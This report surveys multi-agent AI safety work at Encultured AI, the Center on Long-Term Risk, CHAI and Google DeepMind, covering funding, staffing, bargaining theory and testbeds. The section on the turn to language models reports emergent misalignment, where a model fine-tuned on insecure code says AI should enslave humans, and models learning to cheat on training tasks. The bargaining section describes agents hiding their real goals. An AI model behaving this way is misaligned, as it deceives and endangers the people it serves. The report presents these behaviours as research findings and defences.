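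There is even less evidence about the market. The public never saw the game, and the company published no results from any private trials. The founders may have concluded that it would not sell, as some readers had predicted, but those readers knew only what was in the posts and on the website. The person who predicted that the founders would give up within a year may have been right about the difficulty, but nobody outside the company knows when work on the game stopped.

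The move to healthcare only partly followed the company's 2022 plan, which ranked healthcare second to games as a place to run experiments. Critch and Hay had imagined making prosthetics and wearable devices, which would have let them test how well AI helps people with physical tasks. HealthcareAgents works with records and questions instead. The company had chosen games over healthcare because healthcare data was hard to use. It dealt with that problem by not training AI on sensitive data, which protects patients but gives up much of what the service was supposed to provide for research. Critch still calls healthcare a good setting for alignment work, since a helper must respect a patient's autonomy and informed consent. So far there is no public benchmark from this work and no sign that outside researchers have access.

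Critch is still trying to reduce the same kind of risk, so for him the move is a change of method. Encultured's aim, however, seems to have changed. It was founded to give researchers somewhere to test AI systems among people, and its main public business is now a service for patients. Anyone who wanted to try the original idea again would have to start from the 2022 posts, without knowing which of the readers' warnings had proved right.

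## The Center on Long-Term Risk in its own annual reviews

The Center on Long-Term Risk has published plans or reviews for every year from 2021 to 2026, so its changes of direction are much easier to follow than Encultured AI's. Throughout, it has aimed to reduce s-risks. In the early years it mostly researched conflict between advanced AI systems, which it considers a likely cause of suffering on a very large scale. By 2026 it had more people working on harmful traits in single language models, and only a very small team on conflict.

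### Plans, staff and money

| Year | Main research priorities | Staff or hiring plan | Sought from donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Bargaining between learning agents; malevolence | 13.7 full-time equivalents expected | $550,000 (stretch goal $1.5 million) |
| 2022 | Cooperative AI; cooperation with distant agents; AI forecasting | About 14 full-time equivalents | No set sum |
| 2023 | Remedies for AI conflict; tests of language models | 13 employees | $750,000 (main goal $2.17 million, stretch goal $3.18 million) |
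| 2024 | A manual for people who oversee AI; tests of language models | 17 employees | $770,000 |
| 2025 | Experiments on language models; when to intervene | Three new researchers planned | No sum in the plan |
| 2026 | Traits of language models; bargaining; when to intervene | Three to five hires planned | $400,000 |

The "distant agents" of 2022 come from a theory called Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds. Its supporters think that by acting well according to other agents' values, they make it more likely that agents elsewhere in the universe will do the same for them.

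The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* set a budget of $1.83 million for 2021. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* raised that to about 2.8 million Swiss francs ($3.1 million) for 2022, mainly because of the cost of salaries in London. The organization had enough money for 8.8 months and warned that it might struggle to keep operating at that level without its main donor, now called Macroscopic Ventures.

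The Center's staff were advising the same donor on its grants. Partly on their recommendation, the donor made its 2021 commitments to the Cooperative AI Foundation and Conitzer's laboratory. These totaled about ten times the Center's budget for that year. Three of the Center's staff also formed the team that set up the Foundation. The advice to the donor may have done more for the field than any of the Center's papers, though the donor might have made similar grants anyway.

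The Center on Long-Term Risk ran short of money at the end of 2022. It cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30%, and its staff took voluntary pay cuts, which together stretched its funds to six months. It blamed the shortage on "recent events" (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), most likely the collapse that November of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had financed many groups in the effective altruism movement. Its minimum fundraising goal of $750,000 would have paid for nine months, its main goal for twelve and its stretch goal for fifteen.

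The Center did not report in its reviews of 2021, 2022, 2023 or 2025 how much the previous appeal had raised. The best substitute is the total income in its accounts, which Open Charities' *Center on Long-term Risk* lists with the number of employees:

| | July 2021–December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £3,375,081 | £3,043,328 | £2,310,362 |
| Spending | £1,720,947 | £2,007,736 | £2,355,759 |
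| Surplus or deficit | £1,654,134 | £1,035,592 | −£45,397 |
| Employees | 15 | 13 | 17 |
| Net assets at the end | £1,654,134 | £2,689,726 | £2,644,329 |

The Center's appeal for emergency money reflected a real shortage of cash, despite its surplus of £1.65 million. The Center was moving from a Swiss foundation to a new UK charity during those eighteen months, so the income may include money that the foundation had raised earlier. About £570,000 of the net assets were things that the charity used itself, according to the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-term Risk* page, and these could not be spent on salaries. The Center on Long-term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022) lists about £805,000 in the bank and £108,000 of debts. The difference would have lasted about four months at the 2023 rate of spending.

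In its *Budget* for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk expected £2.06 million of income, and it received 48% more. At the end of the year it had £1.9 million in the bank after subtracting its debts and money reserved for grants, according to its *Annual report and financial statements* (2023). That was enough for eleven months at its current rate of spending, close to its main goal of twelve. The accounts don't separate gifts made in response to the fundraising appeal from grants that would have come anyway.

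The next appeal may have done less well. For 2024, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* has a median version with £2.26 million in spending and a larger one with £2.97 million. The $770,000 was apparently for the larger version. Actual spending was £2.36 million, and income was about £750,000 below what the larger budget required, though some donors may have paid in December 2023, which would put their gifts in the previous year's accounts. The Center still had more employees in 2024 than in 2023, and its net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered thirteen months of spending. In late 2025 it asked for $400,000 to hire people and keep a year's reserves, and it was not in danger of closing.

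### Why capable agents might still fight

Clifton's agenda, which set the direction of this research, treated private information and commitment problems as the main obstacles to a settlement. In 2021, Julian Stastny and colleagues at the Center published a paper with Allan Dafoe on how disagreement about what is fair can also cause conflict.

Suppose the two florists, Ada and Bo, can share a wedding order worth £800 in profit if their agents agree on the split. Bo's agent claims that Bo would rather lose the order than take less than £400. Ada's agent can't tell whether this is true, so it may wrongly treat the claim as a bluff. Commitments can also prevent a deal if each agent binds itself to demand £600 before it hears from the other, because neither can then back down. Researchers call this a commitment race, because each side gains by binding itself first.

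Agents that know everything and can keep any promise may still disagree about fairness. Ada will supply three-quarters of the flowers, so her agent asks for three-quarters of the profit, £600. Bo's agent thinks partners should share equally and asks for £400. Both principles are reasonable, but the two demands exceed the total profit by £200.

In 2020 the Center's researchers hoped that AI developers could prevent some of these failures by coordinating on certain features of their systems, including agents' initial beliefs. They planned to study the problem with game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning, and to build a toolkit for experiments. By late 2022 Clifton led a conflict group with six other members. The group had begun to assess specific remedies, including ways to stop AI systems from developing a preference for conflict, ways to avoid commitment races, and advice for a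 manual that overseers of advanced AI could use. It had also begun to test language models for behaviour relevant to cooperation.

### A surrogate goal worked through

One of the remedies they assessed was a surrogate goal, an extra goal that gives an agent something harmless to lose. Tobias Baumann, now one of the Center's trustees, wrote about the idea in 2018. Suppose that each florist's agent can accept an equal split or insist on £600. If both insist, the customer goes elsewhere and the shops start a price war that costs each of them £400. In pounds, with Ada's result first:

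| | Bo's agent accepts | Bo's agent insists |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's agent accepts | 400, 400 | 200, 600 |
| Ada's agent insists | 600, 200 | −400, −400 |

If Bo's agent insists with probability *q*, Ada's agent can expect 600 − 1,000*q* by insisting and 400 − 200*q* by accepting. These are equal when *q* is a quarter. If both agents insist a quarter of the time, neither can do better by changing, and each florist averages £350. One negotiation in sixteen ends in a price war because both agents insist.

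Now suppose that each florist gives their agent a worthless token and builds the agent to dislike losing it as much as losing £400. The florists also agree that if both agents insist, the agents will destroy each other's tokens instead of starting a price war. The customer still goes elsewhere, so Ada and Bo each earn nothing, but they lose nothing either. For the agents, every outcome is as good or bad as it was before, so they still insist a quarter of the time. Each florist's average rises by a sixteenth of £400, to £375.

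This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every principal at least as well off, whichever outcome the agents would otherwise have reached. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the concept. Three of the four outcomes are unchanged, and the fourth goes from −£400 to zero for both florists, so Ada and Bo can both agree to the change even if each expects to win the original negotiation.

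Losing a token must still deter the agents. If they treat the loss as harmless, insisting becomes less risky, and each will insist half the time. One negotiation in four then ends with no order for either shop, and the average falls to £300, which is lower than with the price wars.

### Would agents use it, and would they need help?

Ada could cheat by secretly building an agent that places no value on its token and always insists. If Bo's agent still insisted a quarter of the time, Ada would average £450 and Bo £150. If Bo suspects this, he will refuse the arrangement, so a surrogate goal helps little unless the other side can verify it. In his review of 2023, Clifton wrote that the Center had worked on this problem with Oesterheld and Nathaniel Sauerberg, and that monitoring the agents' computing might be one solution. That could work if an inspector can identify an agent's real goals from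 its computing, which nobody can yet do reliably.

The main objection to this research is that it may be unnecessary, because very capable agents ought to find any arrangement that makes everyone better off on their own. The Center's researchers reply that under some conditions agents would not use such an arrangement by default. For example, an agent might rule out a safe Pareto improvement by committing to a rigid bargaining policy before considering one. In 2026 they tested how willing language models are to make such commitments. The reply is plausible for the first powerful systems, which may act before anybody has thought the matter through. It is weaker for later systems that can inspect each other, because the tools that would let Bo check Ada's agent would also help the agents reach an arrangement by themselves.

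Promoting the idea could also do harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reported progress in understanding when attempts to encourage safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. The florists' tokens suggest one way this could happen. A half-successful attempt that made conflict less damaging without preserving the fear of it would leave both shops worse off. The Center has been open about such criticism, listing Vojta Kovařík's *Formalizing Objections Against Surrogate Goals*, most of which he wrote during a trial period there, among its outputs for 2021.

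### Why Clifton left

Clifton had run the Center with other lead researchers and its director of operations before he became executive director in August 2023. In January 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) announced that he was stepping down. Clifton wrote that he had come to think "we are clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce s-risks, meaning that nobody could say whether such efforts would, on average, lower or raise total suffering.

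The florists' tokens are a small case of the problem. They raise the average to £375 or lower it to £300, depending on how the agents come to regard them. Ada and Bo could run a trial to find out which, but nobody can run a trial on the far future, and a remedy for conflict between AI systems might have many more side effects than a token. A critic could answer that some guesses are better than others, and that a remedy with a clear benefit and only vague possible harms is worth trying. Clifton thought the unknown effects were too large and too numerous for the clear benefit to settle the question.

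This was probably why he left, since he gave up the leadership of a field he had helped to start and said the conclusion came with a sense of loss. The doubts were also several years old. In its review of 2021, the Center wrote that its best ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as doing more research, or not robust enough to act on. It added that some staff were studying how to make decisions under deep uncertainty. By 2025, the three other members of its conceptual research team, Anthony DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had come to a similar view.

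The rest of the staff and the board had not. The researchers who had studied the question most closely doubted the Center's priorities. That is some evidence for their doubts, though people who spend years on a philosophical problem can also talk each other into a mistake. Clifton went to work part-time for the Center's main donor, where he was to lead its grantmaking on animal welfare. He thought that work on animal welfare was more likely to be justified, but admitted that cluelessness might undermine it too. He later became a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

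Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor interim research director. Both took the arguments seriously but thought the Center should continue. Taylor left at the end of August 2025 for Forethought, another research organization. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) explained that she expected to do more good on other problems, largely because she does not hold the suffering-focused ethics on which the Center's priorities rest and so gave its aim less weight. Clifton had still cared about that aim but doubted the means. Cook has led the Center since Taylor left, and Niels Warncke leads its experimental research.

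### The turn to language models

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* committed most of the Center's research effort to an "externally legible" programme of experiments on language models, meaning work whose value outsiders could assess. Staff argued that many remedies for s-risks would depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and other safety researchers, so the Center needed a reputation among them. It hoped to be a leader in one relevant subject by the end of the year. A smaller programme, called strategic readiness, responded more directly to Clifton's doubts and was to work out when a remedy could be trusted to reduce s-risks.

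There were three candidates for the experiments:

- how models develop personas, which are lasting patterns of behaviour and preference
- how models behave in long interactions with each other, including negotiations
- how to make AI systems useful for research on strategy

The Center chose personas. It had planned to choose based on each subject's tractability, fit with the team and opportunities for collaboration. With the second subject, it could have run the legible experiments it wanted and kept working on conflict between agents, so language models alone don't explain the choice.

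The best-known result on personas came from a collaboration. Warncke was a lead author of the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. It gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, which suggests that the model had learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

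The comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change. The 20% is not a rate for ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that brought out the effect and used another model to judge the answers. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about conflict, since each test involved one model and no other agents. It is relevant to s-risk because a malicious system with power could cause suffering on purpose.

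The Center's researchers went on to lead work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so the model has less reason to adopt that behaviour as a general trait. Anthropic found that the method helped stop models from becoming misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks. The Center has also published *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, which warns about the evidence for the method.

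In another project, closer to the old programme, the Center's researchers have used money from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute to study whether training a model in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss, makes it spiteful in other settings. If it does, some ordinary training methods could produce agents that would accept losses to hurt each other. The researchers had not published the results by the end of 2025.

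### A change of method and emphasis

The Center's aim has not changed. It now describes its focus as harmful propensities in AI systems and cooperation failures between them, and it studies both because it thinks they could lead to s-risks. Its research method began to change well before Clifton left. The plan for 2022 mentioned experiments with large language models, and in 2023 Clifton and outside collaborators published Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy that tests how well language models cooperate.

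The larger change since 2025 has been in emphasis. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), six of the eight 2026 summer fellows are working on personas and only one on safe Pareto improvements. In February the Center held a workshop on how AI companies might make such improvements more likely, and in April it published a research agenda on them. But staff wrote that "very limited capacity" was holding the work back, and they set up a four-week online course in August partly to find people to hire. DiGiovanni leads this agenda, although he had come to a view similar to Clifton's by early 2025. He may have changed his mind, or he may think the doubt applies less to remedies that make every party better off.

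The Center's work on personas also partly continues its earlier plans. Malevolence was its second priority for 2021, when it planned to study how a preference for creating suffering could arise in advanced AI. It made little progress that year because a key staff member was ill for most of it. In 2026 it decided to narrow its work on personas to malevolent ones, returning it to much the same question with better tools.

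The shift is a loss for multi-agent safety, though. In 2022 the Center had a group of seven studying conflict between AI systems. If its work on bargaining ended now, most of its remaining research would be on how single models behave. The Center would then have left multi-agent safety without changing its own aim.

The reasons in the 2025 plan explain this shift better than Clifton's doubts do. The Center wanted results that others could check and colleagues at AI companies who might use them. Such results should also make it easier to raise money, though the Center did not give that as a reason. Clifton's doubts should apply to the new work too, because anyone who can't tell whether preventing conflict between AI systems would reduce suffering should have the same trouble with preventing malevolent personas. Staff changes probably also contributed. Clifton had led the conflict research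 for years, and Taylor, who helped choose the new direction, had been in charge of the experiments.

### How far to trust the reviews

The Center wrote most of these reviews partly to persuade donors, which gave it a reason to present its work favourably, so its admissions of failure are more credible than its self-praise. In 2022 it reported that its main series of posts on conflict had attracted little engagement and that it had not shared most of that year's research with its intended readers. In 2020 it had planned to ask outside experts to assess its research, but a year later it admitted that it had not. It has since sought comments on drafts and submitted papers to journals and conferences, which is useful but leaves out work that never reaches that stage.

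Much of the Center's work has not been published. The Center thinks drawing attention to s-risks could itself be harmful, and it conceded in 2022 that its unpublished research made an informative public review difficult. When it reported "significant progress" on the causes of conflict that year, donors had to take most of this on trust. Withholding research may be the right policy, but it also protects weak research from criticism.

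The 2022 appeal included recommendations from outsiders, presumably chosen by the Center, but one recommendation was lukewarm. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another AI safety group, wrote that the Center occasionally made small amounts of progress that he could recognize, and that it spent effort on "obvious dead-ends". He still thought its task was worth attempting because hardly anyone else was trying.

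The reviews are more useful when read in sequence, because each one contains promises that a reader can check against the next:

- At the end of 2023, Clifton planned to draft the manual for overseers within a few months. In 2025 the Center reported summaries of earlier internal work on it, written for collaborators and concerned with bargains between agents that cannot communicate. It was still drafting its proposals to AI companies.
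- The Center aimed to hire three researchers in 2025. Its review of that year names one, Daniel Tan, who had been a summer fellow.
- It planned to add one to three experimental researchers in 2026. Vili Kohonen joined in June, but Tan had been away since May on a sabbatical that may become permanent.

Small organizations often miss targets like these, and the Center changed leaders twice in 2025. Readers can take less on trust with its work on emergent misalignment than with its reviews, because the research is public and OpenAI and Anthropic have both followed it up. Its research on conflict has not been tested in a comparable way.

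## The multi-agent publications of the Center for Human-Compatible AI

The best record of the multi-agent work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is its publication list, together with the careers of its researchers. Unlike the Center on Long-Term Risk, CHAI does not publish yearly plans that readers can check against results, and no separate budget for its multi-agent work is publicly known. CHAI and its affiliates have written dozens of papers on problems with several agents or several principals, but professors at other universities wrote many of them, and some of the Berkeley researchers closest to the subject have moved on.

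### Which papers count

The table below includes papers whose central problem involves more than one AI agent or more than one principal. A paper about the two florists' agents would qualify, as would one about a single agent that manages a shared budget for Ada and Bo, because it has two principals. A paper about an agent that only learns what Ada wants would not qualify, because it has one agent and one principal.

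CHAI's *Research* page lists the center's publications since 2016 by subject. Its one heading for multi-agent work includes some studies that don't fit the rule, on how people form conventions and how banks adopt payment systems, and omits papers on serving several people at once, which the rule covers. The table therefore applies the rule to titles under every heading. Players in an abstract game count as possible AI agents, but people, banks, market traders and computers in a network do not.

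| Year | Entries under the multi-agent heading | Of these, entries that fit the rule | Added from other headings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 2021 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2022 | 27 | 23 | 1 | 24 |
| 2023 | 19 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The figure of 27 leaves out one paper that CHAI listed twice. The seven additions for 2020 are the research agenda ARCHES, two papers on assistants with several principals, and one paper each on helping several people at once, games with many players, fleets of robots, and kidney exchange among people with different preferences. These totals are approximate because anyone who read all the papers would probably reclassify several.

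Two cases show where the rule is hard to apply:

- *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) is about a program that defeats very strong Go-playing systems. Two AI systems play each other, but the paper's main concern is a weakness in one of them, so it does not count. A critic could reply that attacks by other agents are just what multi-agent safety should study.
- *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) may involve only one AI system. It counts because the people giving feedback disagree and each has a claim on what the system does. A 2022 paper on learning from several teachers does not count, since all the teachers could be describing what one person wants.

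The list ends in 2023, so there are no comparable totals for 2024 to 2026. CHAI has announced in its news items the social choice paper and another on representative social choice, which also fits the rule. Two papers is therefore only a minimum for 2024, so it does not show that output collapsed.

The entries in the table reflect the work of a network of researchers more than that of one center in Berkeley. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan wrote or co-wrote 14 of the 58 entries, twice as many as Stuart Russell, CHAI's founder. Wellman and Joseph Halpern of Cornell account for 10 of the 14 entries from 2023. Russell wrote or co-wrote two entries in each year from 2020 to 2022 and one in 2023, so the jump in 2022 did not come from his papers.

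### Agents that read each other's code

The florists' agents both bid high because neither can make its bid depend on what the other will do. Open-source game theory is about agents that can read each other's programs before they act. Such agents can cooperate even if they meet only once.

Suppose Ada's agent bids low if the other agent's program is identical to its own, and high otherwise. If Bo's agent has the same program, both bid low, and each florist loses £100 instead of £200. Bo can't gain by changing his program, because Ada's agent would then bid high and Bo would lose at least £200. But the arrangement is fragile, because both agents would bid high if Bo's programmer added a single space to the code.

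A sturdier program searches for a mathematical proof that the other agent will bid low. It bids low if it finds one and high if it doesn't. This looks circular, because what Ada's agent does depends on what Bo's does, and the reverse. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, gets around the problem. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the theorem guarantees that the system can prove the statement itself. For two agents with this program, the argument goes as follows:

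1. Take the statement "both agents bid low".
2. If this statement has a proof, each agent will find it, learn that the other will bid low, and bid low itself. The statement will then be true.
3. The agents' formal system can establish step 2 from the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both agents bid low.
4. Both agents find that proof and bid low.

Because real programs cannot search forever, Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem to reasoning with limited resources in a 2019 paper in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. He used the result to give a criterion for robust cooperation. An agent of this kind doesn't need its partner to be an exact copy, and it can't be cheated if its logic is sound, because it bids low only when it has proof that the other agent will too.

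Critch, Michael Dennis and Russell described some surprising failures in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). In one, a program that sounds more trusting bids low unless it finds proof that the other agent will bid high, yet two copies of it both bid high. The reasoning is the same as before, with "both agents bid high" as the statement. If that statement has a proof, each agent will find it and bid high, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem the proof exists, so both agents find it. The trusting agents cost their owners £200 each, compared with £100 for the suspicious ones.

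The result also depends on how long the agents search for a proof. If the trusting agents give up before they find it, they fall back on bidding low and do well. Giving the same two programs more computing time can therefore turn cooperation into conflict. A developer who chose between designs by how friendly they sounded, or who tested them only with short searches, could easily pick the wrong one.

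These results are more certain than a contest score because anyone can check the proofs, but they assume that each agent can see the code the other will actually run and prove things about it. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet prove in general what such a model will do. The theory fits simple programs better, and perhaps institutions with strict written procedures.

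### Agents that work with people

CHAI's research on coordination with people mostly falls outside the count, since it usually involves one AI agent and one person working on a shared task. Much of it used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In 2019 Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with copies of themselves played well together but much worse with people. Training the agents with a model of how people play helped them play better with people.

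For example, in a kitchen with two aisles, two copies of an agent can learn that one always takes the left aisle and the other the right, so they never collide. A person who doesn't know this convention may choose the same aisle as the agent half the time. They collide because the agent relies on a convention that only its copies follow, not because it lacks skill. Later papers on CHAI's list examined how to test such agents for robustness (2021) and how little an agent needs to know about its partner to coordinate well (2023). Niklas Lauffer was the first author of the 2023 paper.

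More recent work is about when an agent should ask for help. In 2024 Tu Trinh, Benjamin Plaut, Khanh Nguyen and Mohamad Danesh studied agents that pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations. They found that letting an uncertain agent ask a mentor mostly helped, although their methods had substantial weaknesses. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), the same four researchers turned the problem into an open-source benchmark in which an agent has to learn when to act by itself and when to hand control to an expert. They compared several learning methods on different kinds of tasks and proposed a new way to validate them.

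Suppose Ada's agent handles 100 orders, and each mistake costs her £50. Eighty orders are routine, with a 1% chance of a mistake, and twenty are unusual, with a 40% chance. An expert who makes no mistakes charges £5 an order. If the agent never asks for help, Ada can expect to lose £440. If it always asks, she pays £500. If it asks only about the unusual orders, her expected cost falls to £140. But an agent that wrongly puts its chance of a mistake on those orders at 5% won't ask about them, so Ada's expected cost goes back to £440. The agent's estimate of its own reliability matters most in unfamiliar cases, where that estimate is also likely to be least accurate.

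CHAI's announcement explains what the benchmark is for but includes no scores, so it doesn't show how well any method did. The Concordia contest is better evidence of performance because its full ranking was published. The benchmark would also count under the rule above if the expert were another AI system.

### A declared subject without a public programme

CHAI names multi-agent research as one of its five areas of greatest focus, alongside subjects such as learning people's values and cooperation between humans and robots. Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, again listed multi-agent cooperation as one of five lines of work. Two of the thirteen articles under Russell's name in that report fit the counting rule.

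CHAI mainly wanted AI developers to build systems that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. CHAI (2020) and CHAI (2022) used the same words to describe the need to persuade other researchers to adopt this new model of AI. Two of the 2020 papers extended the model to several principals, but it does not require studying conflict between AI systems.

Individual researchers seem to have decided most of what CHAI did on the subject. Critch is an author of six entries in the table from 2020 to 2022 but none from 2023, by which time he was running Encultured AI and working only part-time at CHAI. Dennis is an author of five entries, including the 2022 paper on open-source games and Lauffer's paper on coordination. According to Russell, Dennis finished his doctorate and went to DeepMind. CHAI has not announced a centrally planned programme, which might have replaced them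 with people working on the same problems.

The available figures for money and staff cover the whole center:

- The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had given CHAI more than $17.1 million by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. Two smaller funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds, had given just under $780,000 and just over $120,000. Open Philanthropy therefore provided about 95% of the money from these three sources.
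- Open Philanthropy also recommended $500,000 over two years for CHAI's interns, to pay for stipends, software and computing.
- In the year to April 2023, CHAI added three postdoctoral researchers, four affiliated faculty members and two graduate students. Its student researchers published 32 papers.
- In October 2022 it held its first government-funded workshop, on provably safe AI, with 51 participants.

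These general figures don't show how much went to multi-agent work. They are also out of date, because in 2026 CHAI's website still listed the 2022–2023 report as its only annual report.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship offers some evidence that the interest continued. CHAI's *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow* (2024) announced that Freedman, a doctoral student at the center, had won a place. Her main subjects are reward modelling, tests of AI models and interpretability, so the fellowship doesn't mean that all her research is multi-agent. She did, however, co-write the social choice paper.

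Lauffer was in the same first group of sixteen fellows. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes him as a Berkeley doctoral student advised by Russell and Sanjit Seshia. Its profile of him does not mention CHAI, and his tie to the center is through Russell and their joint paper. He works on multi-agent learning and on how people and AI systems interact, so his research is the clearest continuation of the earlier work. Two more of the sixteen had ties to CHAI. Russell co-supervises Mark Bedaywi, and Karim Abdel Sadek was to start as an intern at the center in January 2025.

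### What the counts miss

A publication count gives every entry the same weight. ARCHES, which helped start the field, and a guest editorial for a journal's special issue each add one to the 2020 total. Critch's theorem on programs that reason about each other doesn't appear in the table because he published it in 2019. The count also doesn't show whether anyone used a result or whether it made an AI system safer.

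The same research can also appear more than once. Two of the 2023 entries, both on negotiation games, have the same ten authors and are probably versions of one paper. A paper on evaluating strategies appears as a preprint in 2021 and as a conference paper in 2022. Removing such repeats would lower the totals, but the peak would still be in 2022.

Shared authorship makes it risky to compare CHAI with other organizations. Two entries report experiments in which pointless rules helped artificial agents learn to enforce and obey useful ones. Their authors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now at MIT, Gillian Hadfield, who chairs the Cooperative AI Foundation, and DeepMind's Joel Leibo. CHAI and DeepMind could each fairly list these papers, so adding their lists together would count the papers twice.

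Researchers also take their work with them when they leave. Before he came to CHAI, Abdel Sadek interned in David Krueger's laboratory, where Krueger and Dennis supervised him. Dennis was thus still helping to train people for CHAI after he had left it, which a list of CHAI's publications would not show.

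## Google DeepMind's multi-agent papers and software

Google DeepMind has released two testbeds, Melting Pot and Concordia, along with many papers on multi-agent systems. Anyone can download and run the testbeds, so there is some evidence of whether outsiders use the work, unlike with CHAI's publication list. In December 2025, five of the company's researchers proposed a way to keep whole networks of AI agents safe, but most of it has not been built.

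### Melting Pot, 2021 and 2022

DeepMind worked on cooperation between agents before the agendas of 2020. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues used reinforcement learning to study when self-interested agents cooperate in simple games. They hoped the results would help people understand and control larger systems, such as traffic and the economy.

By 2021 Joel Leibo's group was working on how to test such agents. Researchers in other parts of machine learning routinely test systems on examples not seen in training, but multi-agent learning had no standard test of this kind. One obstacle was that each new test seemed to require a new game. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) kept the game and changed the other players instead. Each combination of a game and a set of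 trained background agents made a new test, which gave them more than 80. The second version of Melting Pot, from 2022, has more than 50 games and 256 tests.

The Melting Pot paper gives the example of a manufacturer of self-driving cars, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to do well in either case and cope with unfamiliar drivers. They also have to pass the test of "what if everyone behaved like that?", which Melting Pot runs by filling every place in the game with copies of one agent.

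Agents that had learned to maximize the whole group's reward often coped worse with strangers than agents that had learned to maximize their own. The florists' game illustrates one possible reason. If Ada's agent minimizes the two shops' combined loss, it will always bid low, because a low bid reduces that loss from £300 to £200 against a low bidder and from £400 to £300 against a high bidder. Two such agents do very well together. But if Ada's agent meets a stranger that always bids high, Ada loses £300 a week, when a selfish agent would have lost her £200.

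Melting Pot's main score doesn't measure what happens to the background agents, and entrants in the 2023 contest exploited this. Two years earlier, in the original Melting Pot paper, Leibo and colleagues had suggested also measuring the background agents' rewards, as a sign of how trained agents might affect people, and checking whether any benefit or harm fell evenly on the background agents. They made these measures secondary because they wanted one clear score for comparing algorithms. The contest organizers later recommended measuring the effect on background agents too.

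### Concordia, 2023 to 2026

Concordia replaces both the trained agents and the programmed games with language models. DeepMind introduced it in December 2023 with *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. Alexander Sasha Vezhnevets is the first author and Leibo the last, and five of the ten authors had also co-written the first Melting Pot paper.

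Concordia agents do not learn from rewards. In the standard example, an agent chooses its next action by answering three questions: what kind of situation it is in, what kind of person it is, and what a person like that would do in that situation. The designer can add other components, such as a memory or a planner.

Version 2.0 came out on 4 July 2025 and made the game master, the model that runs the game, as easy to rebuild as the players. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) explain the design in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*. They expected some users to want fair comparisons of AI systems, others to want good stories, and others to want a realistic model of society. Separate components are convenient, and they also help researchers diagnose problems. If an agent keeps failing at negotiation, a researcher can replace only its planner and see whether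 the failures stop.

Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026) lists the later additions to Concordia. In August 2025 the library gained a marketplace where agents can buy and sell goods. In March 2026 it gained an engine that lets agents act at any time instead of in turns, which suits simulations of social media. The 2025 paper had already described the library as having this ability.

The best-documented experiment using Concordia is the contest that the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners ran in 2024. Leibo and Vezhnevets helped write the 2025 report on it. Every entry ran on the same small model from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The 2025 paper on Concordia 2.0 explains how to build such experiments but does not report a new one.

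### How a network might become generally capable

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, on the assumption that the danger lies in a single system. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that it could lie in a network instead. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that a group of lesser agents may reach this level before any single agent does. The argument has five steps:

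1. AI agents have uneven abilities, partly because of differences in their tools and in the code around them.
2. The most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so cheaper specialists find customers.
3. Shared communication protocols let agents from different companies find each other and pass on work.
4. Groups of agents can then do jobs that none of their members could do alone.
5. If the range of these jobs keeps growing, a group may become generally capable although nobody set out to build it, and perhaps before anybody notices.

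Their example of the fourth step is a network of agents producing a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse them. A coordinating agent assigns the work and combines the results. People could also do narrow jobs for such a network while the agents set its goals.

The change could be gradual, or it could happen suddenly if somebody introduced a much better coordinating agent. The signs Tomašev and colleagues would look for are a network that routinely solves problems in many fields that no single member can solve, and a stable, closely connected cluster of agents, which they call an "intelligence core".

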